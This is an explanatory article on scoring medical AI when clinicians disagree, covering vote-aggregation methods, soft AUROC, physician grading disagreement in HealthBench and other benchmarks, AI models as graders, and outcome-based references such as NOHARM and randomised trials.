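Elangovan and colleagues tested their theory on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had independently marked nine findings as present or absent on each of 500 images, and their majority vote set the reference answers. The team compared the reference answers with those of three other radiologists and four models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1.

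The results include accuracy and F1, a score that combines two proportions: how many of the reader's positive calls were right, and how many of the positive images the reader found. F1 gives no credit for correct negatives, so it can be low when a finding is rare. If m is the proportion of positive images, the coin model gives:

expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.9 and 1% of images positive, expected F1 is only 0.15, although expected accuracy is 90%.

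The table shows results for two of the findings. "Support devices" are objects such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Finding | Votes of the five | Images | Accuracy: radiologists | Accuracy: Gemini 3 | F1: radiologists | F1: Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| | 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| | 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
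| | All | 500 | 93% | 72% | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | 66% | 63% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| | 4–1 | 196 | 79% | 72% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | 5–0 | 162 | 98% | 91% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| | All | 500 | 81% | 75% | 0.68 | 0.66 |

On support devices, Gemini 3 was 5 points less accurate than the radiologists when the reference panel split 3–2 and 26 points less accurate when the panel was unanimous. GPT-5.1 had almost the same results. Across all nine findings, the three radiologists averaged 63% accuracy on 3–2 images and 95% on unanimous ones, close to the 60% and nearly 100% that the coin model predicts.

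For an enlarged heart, the radiologists had an F1 score of 0.70 and Gemini 3 had 0.35 on the images where the panel was unanimous. The pooled F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.66 suggest that Gemini 3 was about as good as the radiologists, but they mostly reflect disputed images. The panel had disagreed on 145 of the 151 images that the majority called positive.

That last comparison is fragile because only about six of the unanimous images showed an enlarged heart. The accuracy gap on unanimous images was 7 points, close to the pooled gap of 6. The support-device result is more reliable because it rests on about 158 unanimous positives, but the pooled scores already showed a gap of 21 points there. Pooling made the model look better than it was on clear images, but it didn't hide the problem entirely.

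How much pooling distorts a score depends on how many cases are disputed. Elangovan and colleagues also reanalysed about 200,000 breast screening examinations, most of which the doctors had agreed on. The model's accuracy was 42 points below the expected human level on agreed cases, 25 points below on disputed ones and 41 points below overall. The team simulated the human scores from the same doctors' labels, which guaranteed perfect human accuracy on agreed cases.

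Disputed images can also mislead someone choosing between models. On the chest X-rays where experts split 3–2, the older Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3, but Gemini 3 was ahead on the unanimous ones. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect with skin photographs. The model's overall accuracy was about the same for pictures taken by clinic staff and by patients, between 71% and 74%. On cases where three dermatologists had agreed, it was 82% for the clinic's pictures and 72% for the patients'.

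Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement, along with the number of cases, the number of experts per case and the proportion of positives. This matters most when even experts score poorly. The groups are still approximate, because experts can agree by chance. If radiologists as a whole were evenly divided on an image, five of them would be unanimous 1 time in 16. Unanimous cases are also likely to be easier, so a high score on them alone does not show that a model can handle the cases doctors find difficult.

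### Turning several opinions into one answer

Testers can report scores by how much the experts agreed only if someone has kept each expert's answer. Developers often combine the answers into one, and each method of combining them relies on different assumptions.

A majority vote works best if each expert is usually right and the experts tend to make different mistakes. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade eye photographs for damage from diabetes, first separately and then in discussion until they agreed. Measured against the agreed grades, individual specialists detected 74% to 82% of moderate or worse cases, and their majority vote detected 88%. In the other 12%, at least two of the three had initially graded the damage too low.

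If experts err mainly by overlooking findings, a tester can count a finding as present when any one of them reports it. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) compared this any-reader rule with majority voting by having two panels of three radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays. They measured agreement between the panels with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. For fractures, alpha was 0.64 with majority voting and 0.75 with the any-reader rule. For cloudy areas in the lung, where radiologists disagreed about what they were seeing, the any-reader rule lowered alpha from 0.62 to 0.43.

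Some teams give experienced voters more weight. In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), two senior stroke physicians each had a vote weighted at 0.7, and four medical students each had one weighted between 0.1 and 0.4. This assumes that senior voters are more accurate. When the two physicians disagree on a yes-or-no item, their votes cancel out and the students decide.

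Adjudication resolves disagreements through discussion or a further expert, on the assumption that this brings the answer closer to the truth. Discussion can do so, as in one of Duggan and colleagues' cases, where a lone dissenter measured the patient's heart and convinced two colleagues that it was enlarged. But the study's two panels reached opposite conclusions about the same possible collapsed lung after discussing it. Overall, discussion raised agreement between the panels on fluid in the lungs from 0.30 to 0.44, while agreement on nodules fell from 0.37 to 0.33.

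Elangovan and colleagues argue that testers should treat an adjudicator's answer as one more opinion, because a different adjudicator might have chosen differently. That opinion may also not be independent. In *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification*, a senior expert who could see three colleagues' answers sided with their majority in all 115 treated cases. Discussion can also erase the record of a dispute. The panel in *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions* was instructed to agree unanimously on every image, and the researchers did not keep individual ratings. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) offers a more cautious approach, in which researchers ran their statistical models on both a new set of expert labels and the original ones.

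Statistical methods can estimate a true answer that nobody has observed. The Dawid–Skene model does this for categories, and STAPLE does it for outlines drawn on scans. Both assume that experts make errors. They start with provisional answers, estimate each expert's accuracy against them, and use those estimates to revise the answers. They repeat the last two steps until the results barely change.

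Suppose the computer estimates that one expert is right 95% of the time and two others 70%. The first reports a tumour, the others report none, and both possibilities were equally likely beforehand. The probability of a tumour is then:

(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.78

The more accurate expert therefore outweighs the other two. This calculation assumes the experts make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if they trained together. The assumption is even more doubtful in *The Performance of a Deep Learning-Based Automatic Measurement Model*, which applied Dawid–Skene to four sets of heart measurements from only two radiologists.

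The computer also estimates each expert's accuracy largely from agreement with the others, so it may discount a well-informed minority. Human checks remain useful. For *CLiP, catheter and line position dataset*, experienced reviewers examined 5,100 labels from a modified Dawid–Skene model and disagreed with about 15%. Researchers also often discard the inferred uncertainty. *Blinded, bias‐controlled multi‐rater evaluation of human‐versus‐AI brain metastasis segmentation* describes converting every STAPLE probability to yes or no at a cut-off of 0.5 as standard practice.

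The remaining option is to keep the label distribution, which records how many experts chose each answer. *The problem with the 'truth'* recommends this for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere, because scans, surgery and laboratory results often conflict. A label distribution is informative only if the panel resembles the wider profession, and a panel of three gives a very rough estimate of how the profession is divided.

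Scoring models against the distribution of expert answers instead of the majority answer can reverse which model looks better. Suppose experts split 60–40 in favour of a diagnosis, and one model gives it a probability of 100% while another gives it 60%. If the tester treats the majority answer as certain, the squared errors are 0 for the first model and (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 for the second. Against the distribution of expert answers, they are 0.16 and 0. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the second model is more valuable because its prediction is not falsely certain.

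### Skin photographs with several plausible diagnoses

Doctors often have several diagnoses in mind. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied a data set in which dermatologists ranked possible diagnoses from photographs of a skin problem, choosing from 419 conditions. Earlier evaluations gave a diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second and a third of a point for each third, then kept only the diagnosis with the most points.

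In one case, five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and four listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, but the points put haemangioma narrowly first. Two AI models each produced three possible diagnoses. Both lists included haemangioma, so both models would pass if it were the single correct answer, but only one list included melanoma.

Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate 1,000 sets of weights for the diagnoses, all plausible given the dermatologists' rankings, and identified the top diagnosis in each set. The AI model that omitted melanoma included the top diagnosis in 70% of the sets, or 52% under a second statistical model. For the AI model that mentioned melanoma, the figures were 100% and 99%.

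At least a quarter of cases had significant uncertainty about which diagnosis should come first. When the team assumed the dermatologists were moderately reliable, an AI model's accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable sets of weights, which is enough to change the result of a close comparison.

Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty, but the risk level of many cases remained unclear. This makes it hard to report accuracy on high-risk cases, because the dermatologists' rankings often do not show which cases those are.

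Two dermatologists reviewed some of the most uncertain cases. They attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs, and only a few instances to mistakes. The review was informal, but it suggests that much of the doubt was reducible uncertainty, which an examination or a biopsy might have removed. Asking more dermatologists about the same photographs would make the vote more stable but would not make the diagnosis clearer.

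### Ranking images when the votes are split

Many imaging models give each image a score instead of a yes or no. Testers often judge these models by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive image has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Ordinary AUROC requires every image to be labeled positive or negative. Lionetti and colleagues propose a "soft" version that uses the share of experts who reported the finding.

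Sort the images from the model's highest score to its lowest, and write q for the share of experts who called an image positive. Then:

soft AUROC = (sum of q_j × (1 − q_i) over all pairs with image j ranked above image i) / (n⁺ × n⁻)

Here n⁺ is the sum of q over all images, and n⁻ is the sum of 1 − q.

Suppose ten experts examine four images, and the numbers who report a fracture are 10 for image A, 6 for B, 4 for C and 0 for D. Both n⁺ and n⁻ are 2. A majority vote makes A and B positive and C and D negative. Three models rank the images differently:

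| Model's order | Ordinary AUROC | Soft AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| B, A, C, D | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.75 | 0.79 |

For the order B, A, C, D, image A adds 0.6 × 0 = 0, image C adds (0.6 + 1.0) × 0.6 = 0.96, and image D adds (0.6 + 1.0 + 0.4) × 1 = 2. The total is 2.96, and dividing by 4 gives 0.74. Ordinary AUROC does not reflect that this model ranked a disputed fracture above an obvious one. The third model loses points on ordinary AUROC for swapping B and C, although the experts were nearly evenly divided on both. On soft AUROC, the third model scores higher than the second.

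Even the best possible order scores only 0.84 here, so the usual scale does not apply to soft scores. Lionetti and colleagues also give a version of the formula that pairs each image with itself. Using it would add 0.12 to every soft score in this table without changing the ranking of the models, but scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same version.

Changing the measure altered rankings on real data. Lionetti and colleagues rescored ten models from a public CheXpert leaderboard on five findings, and the leader changed for two of them. For an enlarged heart, the top model fell from first to sixth and the fourth-placed model rose to first. However, the soft scores of the top six were all within 0.004 of each other, so the new ranking is little help in deciding which model a hospital should buy.

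The team also redrew the experts' votes at random 1,000 times to see how stable the rankings were. Soft AUROC was significantly more stable than the ordinary version in only three of nine tasks. A soft version of average precision, another ranking measure, was significantly more stable in eight of the nine.

Soft measures cannot fix a test if experts split evenly on every case. If five of ten experts reported a fracture on every image, each pair of images would contribute 0.5 × 0.5 whichever image the model ranked higher, so every model would get the same soft AUROC.

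### When the vote is the wrong target

All these scores measure how well a model matches expert opinion, which can be wrong. In the 2014 dispute over blood pressure targets, 12 of 17 panel members supported "below 150". A model that gave this answer a 71% probability would have matched the label distribution almost exactly, yet later trials favoured the five dissenters' view. Recording the split would at least have shown that the minority answer was a serious option.

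Whether a tester should resolve a disagreement depends on what the experts disagree about. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives two examples from AI-written medical notes. A note either preserves an instruction to seek emergency care or it does not, so if experts disagree about that, at least one of them has made an error that adjudication should fix. Clinicians may have good reasons to disagree about whether a note is complete enough, and the tester should record that disagreement.

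Most of the evidence for these scoring methods comes from medical images. A rib is either broken or intact, and a better scan may show which. But whether a person with a narrowed carotid artery should accept an early risk for a later benefit also depends on values, which a scan cannot show. If a tester applied the Dawid–Skene model to specialists' answers to that question, the model would treat differences in their values as differences in accuracy.

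A label distribution avoids that mistake but is easy to misread. If 60% of specialists would operate, that does not mean surgery has a 60% chance of being the right choice, or that 60% of patients would want it. The figure also depends on whom the tester asks. A panel of only surgeons might agree more often, which would raise experts' scores on the test, but only because the tester had left out the people who disagree.

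## How often physicians disagree when they grade medical AI

Testers can count how many specialists chose each option on a multiple-choice test, but a chatbot's free-text answer has no options to count, so they usually ask physicians whether the answer meets a written requirement. Physicians often disagree on whether it does, as the grades behind OpenAI's HealthBench show, even though this judgment looks easier than choosing a treatment.

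### More than one case in five

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements that 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases for HealthBench. Each case consists of a conversation about health, an AI model's response and one rubric criterion, which physicians mark as met or not met. At least two physicians graded each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Two people who marked "met" at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. An agreement rate of 77.5% therefore gives a kappa a little under 0.4, just below the range that Landis and Koch call moderate.

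Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the grades into three parts. Differences in physicians' overall strictness account for 2.4%, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria account for 15.8%, because some requirements are harder to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% is everything else, including how a particular response fits a particular criterion, how a particular physician reacts to it, and how consistent that physician is from day to day.

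It would be a mistake to read the whole 81.8% as disagreement. If one response clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, the grades vary even though every physician agrees. The split rate allows a rough estimate of how much of the variation is disagreement. With two graders per case:

variance within cases ≈ split rate / 2 = 0.225 / 2 ≈ 0.11

share of total variance ≈ 0.11 / 0.18 ≈ 0.6

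About three-fifths of the variation comes from physicians who disagreed about the same case. Roughly a fifth comes from differences between responses that the physicians agreed on, and the rest comes from the criteria.

Little in the data predicts which cases physicians will disagree on. The choice of criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagree. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed significantly in how often physicians disagreed once the analysis allowed for the number of comparisons. A computer model that used the full text of each case did no better than chance at predicting disagreement. Physicians did disagree more often on borderline responses than on clearly good ones, partly because the same grades determine both whether a response is borderline and whether physicians disagree on it.

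### Missing facts and unsettled medicine

For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately labelled the kind of uncertainty in the conversation. Some conversations had reducible uncertainty, meaning they left out facts or were ambiguous. In others, the only uncertainty was about medical knowledge itself.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Cases on which graders split |
|---|---|---|
| Information missing or question ambiguous | 3,420 | 28.0% |
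| Only medical knowledge unsettled | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Neither | 2,730 | 13.2% |

The odds that physicians split were more than twice as high when information was missing. Unsettled medical knowledge made no detectable difference, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 18% lower odds to 25% higher. If missing information causes the extra splits, and test writers could prevent them all by supplying the facts, the overall split rate in these cases would fall from about 19% to about 13%. That would take little effort, but most of the disagreement would remain.

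The 13.4% split rate measures how often physicians disagreed about grades, which can be low even when they disagree about treatment. For example, a surgeon and a neurologist who would treat a patient with carotid disease differently can both agree that a response acknowledges the uncertainty if it explains that specialists disagree about surgery and that the choice depends on the patient's priorities. The low rate therefore suggests that physicians can recognise a suitable answer to an unsettled question about as consistently as they can grade an answer to a settled one.

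The grading criteria could also explain part of the gap. Graders may often have judged responses to incomplete questions on whether the responses asked for the missing facts. Criteria about seeking context had the highest split rate of HealthBench's seven themes (30.0%), and criteria about hedging had the lowest (19.2%). The comparison in the table does not appear to adjust for differences in criteria.

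Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of HealthBench cases. There is no majority when the two disagree, and physicians in general may be divided even when the two agree. The overall split rate of 22.5% would be expected if physicians in general divided about 87 to 13 on every case, but also if they were evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest. A tester who wanted to keep the label distribution would need to know which of these is closer to the truth, and two grades per case are too few to tell. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data also cannot separate lasting differences of opinion from one person's inconsistency.

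Physicians are not interchangeable, even though they differ only slightly in strictness. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians used the same European system to sort 30 written cases into three risk classes. Their agreement with the reference answers ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.15 to 0.93.

### Two groups grade the same answers

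In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had two separate groups of physicians grade the same responses by 11 models to 250 cases from a Chinese-language test. Each case has 30 yes-or-no criteria, which gives 82,500 pairs of decisions. The first group had 90 members, 80 of them residents, who are doctors still in training. The second group was more senior, with 45 physicians and no residents.

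Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Macro-F1 averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model had written the responses. Each group marked slightly more than half of the criteria as met, and random marking at those rates would score about 0.50. The average corresponds to agreement on roughly 77% of decisions, almost the same as in HealthBench. Kappa is higher than in HealthBench, at about 0.55, because "met" and "not met" were almost equally common.

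The physicians disagreed mostly about certain responses. In one case, a patient with long-standing diabetes reported chest tightness on exertion, worsening dizziness and a near-faint. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a plausible overview of high blood pressure, possible nerve damage and warning signs of heart trouble. Many criteria required more specific advice, such as when to seek emergency care or a warning not to adjust medicines without a doctor. The physicians disagreed about whether general advice was enough, and macro-F1 for this response was only 0.253. Careless mistakes would rarely push agreement so far below 0.50, so the two groups probably applied different standards. For Grok 4.1 Fast's response to the same patient, macro-F1 was 0.921.

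This kind of disagreement is about how to read a criterion, and the test writer can reduce it by stating whether implied advice counts. Some responses may also have looked more divisive than they were because the mix of physicians grading them varied by model.

Zheng and colleagues also asked physicians from leading hospitals to write their own answers to 285 cases, and other physicians graded them. The answers met 34% of the criteria (2,904 of 8,550). The 11 AI models met between 40% and 52% of the criteria on the full test, even though the AI grader that scored them was stricter than either physician group.

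An answer scores well on a list of 30 criteria by covering everything, but a physician writing to a patient may mention only the few things that matter most. The scores therefore don't show that the models are better doctors. The models did best on general requirements such as disclaimers and safety advice, meeting about 60% of these but only 39% of the criteria about the clinical content of the case. Zheng and colleagues gave no credit to responses that met fewer than ten criteria, the physicians' average. The median physician answer met nine, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have scored zero.

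### A second panel without the patient's records

Graders can also disagree when they share a reference answer. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), pairs of specialists reviewed 300 cases from a public hospital in South Africa. Each pair agreed on a diagnosis, then scored one AI model's assessment of the same patient from 1 to 5 on four measures: the diagnosis, the list of alternatives considered at admission, the reasoning and the patient's safety. A second panel later rescored 30 of these AI assessments using the first panel's diagnosis and reasoning, but without seeing any of the patients' records.

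In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026), the two panels gave exactly the same score only 30% to 37% of the time, depending on the measure. Weighted kappa was 0.41 for the diagnosis and 0.15 for the list of alternatives. The parallel RAND/UCLA panels worked from the same evidence, but in this study the second panel knew much less than the first, so the low agreement reflects differences in information as well as judgement.

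Three AI models, used together as a "jury", scored the diagnoses from the same limited material. Some of their disagreements with the first panel show how much the missing records mattered. In one case, the specialists rated a diagnosis as dangerous because doctors manage a stroke differently in a younger patient, but the jury did not know the patient's age. Another disagreement arose because the specialists mistakenly marked an AI model down for missing tuberculosis, which it had listed.

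Rouillard and colleagues also counted severe errors, in which the first panel thought a diagnosis risky and another grader rated its safety at least three points higher. The rate was 16.7% for the second panel and 4.2% for the AI jury. But the second panel rated only two of the nine diagnoses that produced severe errors, so its rate must reflect only one or two errors, too few to show that AI graders are safer than physicians. The jury's three models also tended to miss the same cases. In five of the eight cases that at least one model got wrong, at least two were wrong, so averaging their ratings did little to remove the errors.

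The first panel's diagnoses may have been less reliable than their role as the reference answer implies. Bassett and colleagues asked their most senior specialists to review the 20 cases where the AI models and the first panel disagreed most, and the reviews suggested that the models' combined diagnoses were better than the panel's. Because these cases were chosen for extreme disagreement, they cannot give the panel's error rate on the other 280. But in any of the 20 where the models were right, a grader who always agreed with the first panel would have penalised the better diagnosis.

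### AI models as graders

Physicians are slow and expensive graders, so many testers now use AI models instead. They usually justify this by showing that the AI grader agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other.

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) checked this on GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to responses from clinicians and AI models. The table compares agreement between physicians with the best result from three general-purpose models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

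| Task | Physicians with each other | Best AI grader with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of difficult published cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Diagnosis in an emergency department | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Structured diagnostic reasoning | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Management decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

Two scores count as agreeing if they are within one point on a scale from 0 to 5 for the first two tasks, or within 10% of the full scale for the others. The percentages are therefore easier to compare across a row than down a column.

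No single model matched the physicians on all five tasks. On structured diagnostic reasoning, Gemini agreed well with physicians, but GPT-5 agreed only 30% of the time and Claude 28%. The average score for the same responses was 74% with Gemini as the grader and 57% with Claude, so a developer could gain or lose 17 points by switching between them. No grader was consistently strict. Claude, for example, scored the published cases well below the physicians and the emergency cases slightly above them.

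Buckley and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, PrecepTron, on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. Agreement rose from 82% to 92% on the published cases and from 46% to 61% on structured reasoning. PrecepTron's scores also matched the main findings of five earlier studies without new human grading. This makes it useful for testing new models against an old standard, but Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that it reproduces the preferences and biases of each study's panel. For example, its scores will be too high if the original physicians graded too leniently.

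AI graders tend to agree with physicians more when the question is narrow. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a jury of ten AI models judged whether particular facts appeared in clinical summaries. Its kappa with the majority verdict of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician, although the confidence interval for the difference just includes zero. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, an AI grader and a senior ophthalmologist had a kappa of 0.79 on whether answers about eye problems were accurate but only 0.44 on whether they were complete, which depends on how much the grader thinks a patient needs to know.

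Physicians do not agree especially well even when they are matched to the specialty of each question. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, physicians compared pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale. Two physicians who saw the same pair gave ratings within one point of each other 74% to 77% of the time. Weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five measures and only 0.09 on the fifth, how easy an answer was to verify.

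The physicians in that study preferred OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, to three general-purpose models. The AI graders generally also ranked OpenEvidence first but ordered the other systems differently. On a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), average agreement with the physicians' ranking was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers. Combining the three graders gave −0.07.

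Which model physicians rate highest may depend on how the study is done. *Medicine*, Dennstädt's news report for heise, describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which general-purpose models outperformed OpenEvidence. In that study, 12 physicians from one institution scored each answer separately on fixed scales. The study that favoured OpenEvidence used 149 physicians from 36 states, but OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed it. The two studies also used different questions, so the difference in graders cannot be assumed to be the only reason for the opposite results.

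### Why matching physicians is a low bar

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) report that in *MedHELM*, a large collection of medical AI tests, an AI jury agreed with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agreed with each other, with intraclass correlations of 0.47 and 0.43. The comparison used only 56 responses, and the 95% confidence interval for the jury's correlation was 0.10 to 0.69. The responses came from two data sets, and the jury's correlation was higher than the clinicians' on one (0.63 against 0.52) and lower on the other (0.31 against 0.46).

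A larger sample would make these figures more precise, but agreement still would not be evidence of good judgement. Bedi and colleagues also tested BERTScore, a program that measures how similar a response is in meaning to a reference text. Its agreement with the clinicians' ratings was 0.44, also slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other, but that does not make it fit to decide whether a treatment plan is safe.

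Graders can beat human agreement simply by being more consistent. Suppose the scores of two physicians have a correlation of 0.43 because both partly follow a shared standard, and the rest of each score is random noise. A grader who applied the shared standard perfectly would have this correlation with either physician:

√0.43 ≈ 0.66

A grader with a correlation of 0.47 would therefore exceed the physicians' agreement with each other but fall well short of what is possible. Borgohain and Mariathas similarly suspect that the MedHELM result reflects greater self-consistency rather than better judgement.

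The shared standard can also be wrong. Kaul and Khurshid's recount showed that HealthBench's agreement data are consistent with a wide range of accuracy for GPT-4.1 as a grader. A rubric can have the same problem if it gives credit for the wrong thing. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens (about 40 words) of difficult published cases that normally exceed 1,000 words. Its list of ten possible diagnoses earned credit for a correct diagnosis in 42% of cases, although its first choice was correct in only 12%. With equally little information, it often earned 80% of the available marks on management questions. Physicians and AI graders could agree perfectly on such marks even if the marks mostly reward good guesses.

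### Scoring by what happens to patients

Kaul and Khurshid argue that clinicians' agreement is no substitute for treatment outcomes. They accept that people should judge whether an AI model is empathetic or respects social norms, but they want tests to use data on what happened to patients when the question is whether a treatment works. Among 4,609 published clinical evaluations of language models, they found 789 that nominally dealt with treatment, and 702 of those relied on guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 were reusable tests of treatment that involved real outcomes.

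In one of their examples, an 87-year-old woman with heart disease was taking diltiazem, a heart drug that can cause leg swelling, and furosemide to treat the swelling. The furosemide was lowering her potassium. OpenEvidence followed heart failure guidelines and recommended more furosemide. Her physician recognised that the diltiazem was causing the swelling, stopped it, reduced the furosemide and treated her successfully. A grader who checked only whether the advice followed the guidelines could have approved OpenEvidence's plan.

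One patient's recovery cannot prove which plan was better, because nobody knows how she would have done on the other one. This is also the main obstacle to using patient records as reference answers. As in the carotid registries, doctors choose who gets each treatment, and if they operate mainly on fitter patients, a model that recommends surgery for everyone will appear to be right.

Kaul and Khurshid therefore prefer randomised trials as the reference, with carefully analysed patient records used where no trial is available. A model would predict the result of a completed trial. Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge that trials can be too small, lose participants or exclude the patients doctors usually see. But they argue that a model can learn to predict how such flaws affect a result, which would help separate the bias from the treatment's real effect.

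There are also practical problems. Medical records are scattered across systems, and data in the same format may have different meanings in different systems. Published trial results may already be in a model's training data, so a correct prediction could come from memorization. Existing tests of trial prediction often measure something other than benefit to patients. One counts a trial as a failure if it recruits too few people, and another uses share prices to infer missing results.

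Even a good trial may not show which of two models is more accurate. The CREST-2 result for carotid surgery was so imprecise that it would be consistent with both a model that predicted a 4-point benefit and one that predicted a 1-point harm. The stenting result was clearer, but few patients had a stroke with or without a stent, so whether one patient later has a stroke is very weak evidence of whether the advice was good.

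Trial data can supply the figures for a reference answer to the carotid question, but the recommendation depends on how the patient weighs the early risk against the later benefit.

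## Building reference answers that keep the disagreement

A reference answer for the carotid question needs the trial figures, the treatments that a reasonable specialist might choose, and a record of how much specialists disagree. The safety test NOHARM already includes some of this, because its makers asked several physicians to rate every treatment option instead of writing one correct answer.

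### Three ratings for every option

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is based on 100 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient. Eight AI models suggested good and bad actions for each case, and physicians merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 options, such as ordering a particular blood test. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each option, producing 12,747 ratings.

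The physicians rated options on the RAND/UCLA scale from 1 to 9, but in NOHARM's version the distance from 5 also measures how much harm an error could cause. A model could cause severe harm by leaving out an option rated 9 or recommending one rated 1. Scores of 8 and 2 mean moderate harm, and 7 and 3 mean mild harm. A severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one, so Wu and colleagues call an error severe only if all three physicians did. Raters could also link options as acceptable alternatives, such as two equivalent antibiotics.

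NOHARM classes options scored 4 to 6 as uncertain. It does not count recommending or omitting one as harm, and it gives each a third of the weight of a mild option. Suppose a model recommends one essential action (weight 24) and one uncertain action (weight 1/3). The weighted share of its recommendations that experts rated appropriate is 24 / 24.33, or 98.6%. So recommending an uncertain treatment as if everyone agreed barely lowers the model's score, and explaining that specialists disagree does not raise it.

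The uncertain category also mixes different kinds of options. Because raters ignored cost, it can include both a harmless but pointless scan and a treatment whose large benefits and large harms are about equal. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the category includes many wasteful actions. They don't describe a separate label for options on which the raters split.

Three raters will also miss many real disagreements. If specialists are split 40–20–40 between low, middle and high ratings, a panel of nine would call an operation uncertain about 71% of the time, as calculated earlier. A panel of three would do so only about 30% of the time if its median rating decides the category.

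Wu and colleagues report that the three ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of appropriate and inappropriate options. This figure leaves out the uncertain options, where disagreement seems most likely. The choice of cases also favoured agreement, because every specialist reviewer had to approve a case and its recommendations before it entered the test. In 61% of cases, reviewers adjusted the recommendations or added missing details. Requiring unanimous approval makes sense for a safety test, but it probably removed many contested questions.

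In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. It risked severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems, so a model cannot do well on NOHARM by avoiding every decision. The same check would help any test that accepts uncertainty.

### Three reasons for a 5

A middle rating is much more useful when the rater explains it. In *Initial specialist validation of clinical decision support recommendations* (Jannati, Toro-Serey and colleagues, 2026), five neurologists rated the advice that primary care doctors get from a tablet-based memory test. The study comes from Linus Health, which makes the test, but none of the neurologists had ties to the company.

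The neurologists rated most advice about memory problems as appropriate, but several items had medians of about 5. In written comments, they gave a different reason for each. Some wanted a doctor to examine the patient's movements before the software gave advice on possible tremor and Parkinson's disease, so this uncertainty was reducible. For one type of brain impairment, they could not follow how the software had reached its conclusion. The advice on referral for new Alzheimer's drugs was still preliminary because experts had not yet published recommendations for using them.

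Five people are also too few for a stable result. The intraclass correlation for the panel's combined ratings had a median of 0.61 across patients but 0.25 across types of recommendation, and one neurologist gave consistently lower scores than the others. The panel gave its ratings in June 2023. By the time the study appeared in June 2026, Linus Health had replaced the advice on Alzheimer's drugs, so the panel's median rating of 5 applies to a version no longer in use.

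### Partial credit from a panel's votes

Medical schools have long had a way to score students on questions that divide experts. In a script concordance test, the student reads a short case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then learns a new fact. The student chooses how the fact changes the diagnosis or treatment, from −2 (much weaker) to +2 (much stronger), with 0 for no effect. A panel of experienced clinicians answers the same questions separately, and their votes set the marks. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, give the usual rule:

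credit for an answer = votes for that answer / votes for the most popular answer

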